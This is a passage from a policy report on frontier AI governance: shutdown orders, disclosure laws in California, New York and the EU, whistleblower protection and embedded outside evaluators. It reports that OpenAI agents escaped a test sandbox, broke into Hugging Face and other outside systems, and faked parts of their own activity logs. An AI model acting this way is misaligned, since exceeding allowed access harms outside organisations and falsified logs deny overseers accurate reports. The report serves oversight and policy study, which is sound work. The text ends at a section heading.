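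A government could also abuse the power to order a shutdown, for example to punish a company that had criticised it. The House bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the bill sets no standard of proof. A developer could lose many of its model's customers in a few weeks, even if it eventually won the appeal. If orders expired after, say, seven days unless a judge extended them, the government could still act quickly in an emergency.

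Leaving the switch with the company, as Kennedy suggests, removes the political risk but relies on people who lose revenue by pressing it. The two approaches can work together. The company should have a duty to act first, and the government should step in if it fails to. Whoever holds the switch, hackers would want control of it because it could take down a service used by hundreds of millions of people. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown from separate devices would make an attack harder, but it would delay the shutdown by a few minutes in a real emergency.

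Operators also need practice. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending unintended orders to the stock market. Staff trying to fix it made the problem worse by removing new code from the machines that were working properly. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Knight's engineers could have stopped the trading, but they had no written procedure for an emergency like this.

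An AI company could rehearse a shutdown by moving one per cent of its customers to an older model for an hour, then stopping every copy of the current model in one data centre. Staff would time each step, note which services failed and check whether internal test agents had also stopped. The House bill requires an inspection only after the Secretary has ordered a shutdown. An annual drill with a government observer would reveal faults in the shutdown process before it was needed.

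## Requiring developers to disclose what they build and what goes wrong

Before a government can shut down a dangerous system, it must learn that the system exists and what it has done. While a model is in testing, usually only the developer's staff know this. Transparency laws require the developer to tell someone outside the company. Such requirements have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

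*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California's law leaves companies to design their own precautions. Legislators who act before they understand a fast-changing technology may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law should produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies know most about the risks, so the law relies on them to choose and explain their precautions, and public bodies then check what they say. Ziosi et al. accept that California still needs better ways to check these explanations and fuller incident reports.

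### What a rule can ask for

| Item | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework (which dangers the company tests for, and what it will do about them) | Researchers and prosecutors, to compare the company's conduct with its promises |
| Report on each new model | Customers deciding whether to rely on it, and outside researchers |
| Incident reports | Regulators, possible victims, and other developers with the same weakness |
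| Risk summaries for models used only inside the company | Governments, which may otherwise hear of the most capable models months late or never |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Regulators, to learn whether the other disclosures are true |

The first two items are suitable for publication. Incident reports and internal summaries may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, so legislators usually require developers to send them to an agency in confidence. That protects secrets, but the public has to trust the agency to act on what it receives.

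### The three laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes some duties on every developer of a frontier model and more on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

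In Europe, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs for its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The Act still requires companies that have not signed to report serious incidents, but only "without undue delay".

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
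|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research is exempt | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 FLOP |
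| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Report on each model | Published by the day of release | Published by the day of release | Goes to the AI Office before release |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to the schedule | Mostly outside the Act until the model reaches the market |
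| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| What may be withheld | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security | The same | Almost nothing from the AI Office, but most of it from the public |
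| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a slow internal investigation can postpone the report. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes another difference, which may matter more over time. New York's regulator can write further rules, whereas only the legislature can change California's definitions.

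Both states cut their maximum fines by 90% before finishing their laws. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of late amendments. New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be about $900 million. Both states also require frontier developers below the revenue threshold to report incidents, but only developers above it can be fined for failing to report.

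The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. The law firm Freshfields points out that general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, so a lawyer should check which deadlines apply. The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

### One break-in under all three

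Suppose an agent breaks into an outside company's servers during testing, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. California and New York both require a report of any "critical safety incident", and both define it in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
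- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Under California's SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model's weights until somebody was hurt. Legislators could have used the better definition in the law's whistleblower protections, which also covers weight thefts that cause only property damage.

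Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last of the four could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its wording in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of set targets, not an attack on a real company. A materially increased risk of catastrophe would be hardest to show, in their view, because the attack did little measurable damage. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident.

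The evidence of deception has since become stronger. By late August, METR and Redwood Research had found that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, had already told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute actually excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, so a future break-in during testing could still count.

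In Europe, OpenAI probably did have to report part of the attack. Signatories of the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that their model was responsible is enough to require a report. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the duty would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but probably not the research model that ran most of the agents. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was research, but that is harder to defend once the agents have reached another company's servers.

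Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and pretending that New York's law was already in force, the answers are:

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI report? | Probably not, and the state agrees | Probably not, on the same definition | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| To whom? | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
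| By when, if it counts? | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| What would the public see? | Anonymous, combined figures in a yearly report, from January 2027 | The same, from January 2028 | Nothing, unless OpenAI or the Commission chose to publish |

OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. Its statement also contained more than the four items California would have required: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED observes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, so a victim may have a stricter duty to disclose an attack than the company whose agents broke in.

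If the agents had broken into a hospital and injured a patient, the attack would probably have counted as a critical safety incident in both states. Danger alone would probably not have been enough, because a loss of control counts only once it has caused death or injury. If the incident had also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI would have had to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that risk. The European deadline would have been two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital.

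Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. It would be harder to argue that European law does not cover the German case, though the Commission could not yet issue fines in May.

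A better trigger would be simple enough for an engineer to apply during an incident. For example, developers could have to report whenever an agent gains access to any outside computer without permission, whether or not it does harm. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose a security failure. They would allow a brief notice during the emergency and a full report afterwards. As they argue, regulators need a report to work out whether a model was deceptive or the risk has grown, so it makes little sense to require proof of either before requiring a report.

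*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's August request for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. A wider disclosure duty would also bind rivals that have disclosed nothing, so the request serves OpenAI's interest as well as the public's.

### Employees who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they have done in response. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove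 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a strong protection because employees can rarely prove what their managers were thinking.

The rule covers few people, however, because it protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility, including one that removed contractors. An engineer who builds training software and notices forbidden internet traffic may not qualify. Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably have been unprotected both because of his job and because he published his warning on X. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report illegal conduct to the government, but it helps less when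 the conduct is dangerous but legal, as the Hugging Face attack seems to have been under SB 53.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general law already protects former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety. In Europe, the code requires signatories to protect whistleblowers, and the AI Office has run a confidential channel for them since November 2025.

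The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors, and to add the agency that receives incident reports to the list of people they may tell. A good reporting channel would have to carry information beyond the managers of a single team. At OpenAI in May, one team knew about the message board, but the people running the later response did not.

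### What companies have published

The leading American developers all publish safety frameworks, and began doing so before any law required it. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Because a company must comply with the framework it writes, it has an incentive to make few commitments and keep them vague.

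In the first prominent allegation of a breach, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, which called for protections against deception and sabotage by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Either reading may be fair, but the company that wrote the ambiguous sentence also gets to interpret it, unless the attorney general is willing to go to court over a penalty of at most $1 million. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" could help if the state's new office writes rules on how much detail is enough.

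Reports on individual models have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. SB 53 would now forbid that gap. But it gives outsiders no time to react, since the report may be published with the model. The European rule is better for this purpose because the AI Office receives its report first.

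California has not made public how many incident reports it has received. Its Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing combined figures in January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant State Assembly committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A count of zero would leave that unclear, because companies might be hiding incidents or the definition might be so narrow that nothing has met it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and the state sued OpenAI in November, but neither has yet led to a fine.

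### Scoring the disclosures

Outside groups provide a rough check by scoring companies' openness. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Evidence of incident reporting was thin even for these three. OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists "no information found" for a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. The company may have one that it has not disclosed.

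The summer 2026 edition assessed nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED. The institute campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so readers might discount its grades somewhat. This finding is easier to trust than a letter grade because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. It is also a small success for disclosure, since a company could have dropped an unpublished promise without anyone noticing.

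The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use the model. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the indicators were harder and new companies were added. IBM scored 95, though it does not compete at the frontier and so may have had less to lose by disclosing. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are.

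### Reasons for keeping quiet

Developers give two main reasons for withholding information, security and trade secrets, and both are sometimes good reasons. A report explaining how an agent escaped its sandbox could help someone else's agent do the same until engineers fix the flaw. Details of a training method could save a rival months of work.

Neither reason applies to most of what a regulator or the public needs to know. A hacker or competitor would rarely benefit from knowing the date of an incident, which model was involved, how many outside systems it reached or how long the company took to notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI let outside investigators publish a long account that included the agents' own reasoning, after a review for sensitive material, and then asked for stricter disclosure rules. It is unlikely to have done this if it thought so much openness would be ruinous.

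The case against disclosure is even weaker when companies report to an agency in confidence. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But the Act does not require it to send the full version to anyone. Letting the regulator read any redacted passage on request would discourage excessive redaction with almost no harm to real secrets. There would still be a real danger of hackers or careless officials leaking the agency's files, so the agency would need security to match.

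Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also discourages companies from disclosing failures, though they mention this reason less often. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, a company that reports a failure gets more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Requiring every company to report removes part of that disadvantage. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but nobody knows yet whether courts and customers will see it that way.

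A badly written disclosure duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. California requires companies to submit summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use of their models, so a company that assesses less has less to submit. The company's framework must describe how it assesses those risks, which limits how far it can cut back, but the law sets no minimum for the assessment.

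### Reports that nobody acts on

Even a full and honest report has no effect unless someone acts on it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets it pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal authorities, but gives it no power to order a fix or delay a release. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit officials' ability to share what companies tell them about internal models, even though the federal government is usually better placed to judge a threat to national security.

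In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The controls may have been good enough, and OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public beforehand, but California's law did not require any official to agree that the controls were good enough.

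An agency also needs staff who can understand the information it receives. New York can pay for them by charging large developers a share of the cost of running its new office. These developers must also file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years, so the office knows whom to call when something goes wrong.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

Some members of Congress want one federal rule to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

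More recent proposals offer federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two representatives and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations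 on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

The federal bill's incident reporting rules are clearly stronger than those in the laws it would displace. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts unauthorised access to weights and loss of control as reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt, so a break-in like July's would very probably qualify. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and large developers would undergo a yearly audit. The bill also measures size partly by spending on AI, so it could cover a company that spends billions but earns less than $500 million. It would still miss a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, because the fuller duties begin only above $50 million.

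The argument against an override is that if the federal definition turned out to have a gap, only Congress could fill it. California and New York could write their laws in 2025 because no federal law stopped them. Obernolte's side can reply that a developer can't sensibly follow fifty different reporting forms during an emergency. That is true, but New York and Illinois used California's definition of an incident, so the state rules vary less than fifty separate forms would.

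By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless members pass it first, and New York's law takes effect in the same week. SB 53 already contains a compromise that the sponsors could use if they try again. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict, and requires the office to withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule stops meeting that standard.

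## Testing by outsiders and permission to release

A developer's safety report covers only what its own staff looked for. Outside testers may look for other things, and a licensing authority could refuse to permit the model's release. Companies and politicians use the phrase "independent evaluation" for several arrangements that differ greatly in what outsiders can see and do.

### From the public interface to a licence

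| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who pays | Who chooses the outsider | Can the outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through the public interface | The released model's answers and actions | The tester, sometimes with free credits from the company | Nobody, since anyone with an account can do it | No |
| Early access | Unfinished versions and the version about to go on sale | Donors, taxpayers or the company | The company | No |
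| Audit of company procedures | Internal documents, written answers, interviews | Donors or the company | The company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Tools, records and staff inside the company, for weeks or months | Donors or the company | The company | No, under present agreements |
| Licence | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Taxpayers, or the applicant through fees | The law | Yes |

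Tests through the public interface have an advantage over the next three arrangements because the company can't easily prevent them or censor the results. But they begin after release, and the tester can't see how the company trained or used the model beforehand.

Early access lets outsiders start testing sooner. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and two other private groups had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. OpenAI could still release the model whenever it liked. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model. METR added that testing abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

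Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests fall short. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models may recognise the tests. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would like to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. However, the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument.

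An audit of procedures deals with the second problem, though audits vary in depth. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal material and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For the August 2026 report, the reviewers worked only from the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto right weakens every review published under it, because readers can't know whether a less favourable one went unpublished.

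### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access," which would let them report incidents, help assess the training process, and check that Anthropic kept its promises.

On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also says that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

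METR followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, but it gave up the veto it had held over the August review, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

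Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should see information the company cannot publish, such as details of its computing power, and then give the public their reasoned conclusions. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research came out three weeks after the announcement. It gave the public a figure that the company hadn't produced itself, and it led to calls for new regulation.

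### How far the comparison with banks goes

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, government examiners work for long periods inside the largest banks, reading internal records and questioning staff. They publish little of what they find. They can order a bank to correct a problem, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

METR is in nearly the opposite position. It can publish, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and it assesses Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has close ties to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues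 that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

That is a good argument against relying on METR alone, but a weaker one against giving METR access, since six evaluators without legal powers can still discover something and publish it. Legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

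### OpenAI's more restricted version

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory).

Transluce has published the fullest terms for testing by outsiders. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the unredacted findings.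 Transluce judges the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-like access.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but an especially serious restriction bars it from publishing results about any such model. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was also internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, the board's committee would learn about it but the public would not.

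Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

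NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a worry may find it safer to say nothing. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. Chance conversations and old messages might have shown an outsider the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May.

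OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In October it had fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI may still widen the access, but so far his description is accurate.

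### What METR could check after the break-in

METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the terms of access matter. OpenAI and the investigators first planned a two-day visit. OpenAI then invited them back twice, once to answer questions about how it had selected the data and once to supply a fuller set. The investigators began with about 285 records of individual agents and ended with about 1,300.

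The extra visits changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, meant a stage of a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the public might have read a much less accurate account of who was coordinating the agents.

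METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI it got some of it:

| What METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the agents |
| Complete records | A little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Fairly detailed conversations with nine researchers |
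| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Experiments that remove some training data to find the cause | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run the locked-away model either. That was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each set of data. They didn't examine whether the agents had attacked anyone else through the same message board, or how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

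METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report looks like a favour to OpenAI. But an investigator with a legal right to enter would not face this pressure, because access would not depend on an invitation.

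### Who pays, and who is qualified

Money creates the same pressure, because an evaluator that lives on fees from the companies it tests risks losing income if it offends them. Anthropic's principles say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR meets the second condition fairly well, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Accenture is a harder case because it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's model, Claude, to look safe. In December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to help large firms adopt Claude. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest.

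Governments could reduce this dependence by charging every frontier developer a levy, as New York can do to fund its new office, and by assigning an evaluator to each developer. The companies would still pay, but they could not choose a lenient evaluator.

A levy wouldn't produce qualified people immediately. METR and Apollo have each sent only six people to the one pilot whose team size is known. METR is also working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot in its methods would affect testing at two of the leading developers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The people with the most relevant expertise mostly work for the companies, which can pay them far more. Former employees are the quickest source of new evaluators, so OpenAI's protocol sensibly covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off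 periods.

Outsiders with deep access also give hackers another way in. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds a company's secrets will need security close to the company's own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

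- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

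The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It usefully covers training as well as release, so a company that followed it would have been watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But it sets no standard for how good the controls must be. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed even if it covers only half of what the company's agents do. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilots plausibly satisfy the accord even though they fall short of Altman's earlier promise, which suggests how little the third layer requires.

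The signatories and the White House disagree about whether this is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The text leaves open whether laws will follow. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. All but one of the accord's layers consist of people inside the company, and that report is a reason to doubt that executives will always heed their warnings.

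### Four proposals for binding review

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed rules that would give the government a role in the testing and release of AI models. The proposals differ on who tests a model, what can stop its release, what has to be proved, and whether state laws stay in force.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do | What would justify it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
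| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A programme at the Department of Energy | Penalise anyone who deploys an advanced system without taking part | Failure to take part | No override |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Still in dispute | Block a release, which the company could challenge in federal court | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Override |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Ask a judge to block a model's release or use | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | Partial override |
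| FRONTIER Act in the House | Outside auditors, once a year for large developers | Fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day | A violation of the Act | Bar on new state duties covering the same subjects |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill in 2025. It would make testing compulsory but wouldn't set a score that a model must reach. That makes sense while nobody knows what a safe score would be, though a developer might release a model that had done badly. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The Senate has not passed the bill.

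The other Senate proposal has more powerful backers: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the proposal would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test the models. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text by mid-September. Until they publish one, nobody can judge the standard of proof, because "unsafe" could mean anything from a small chance of disaster to a near certainty.

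### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

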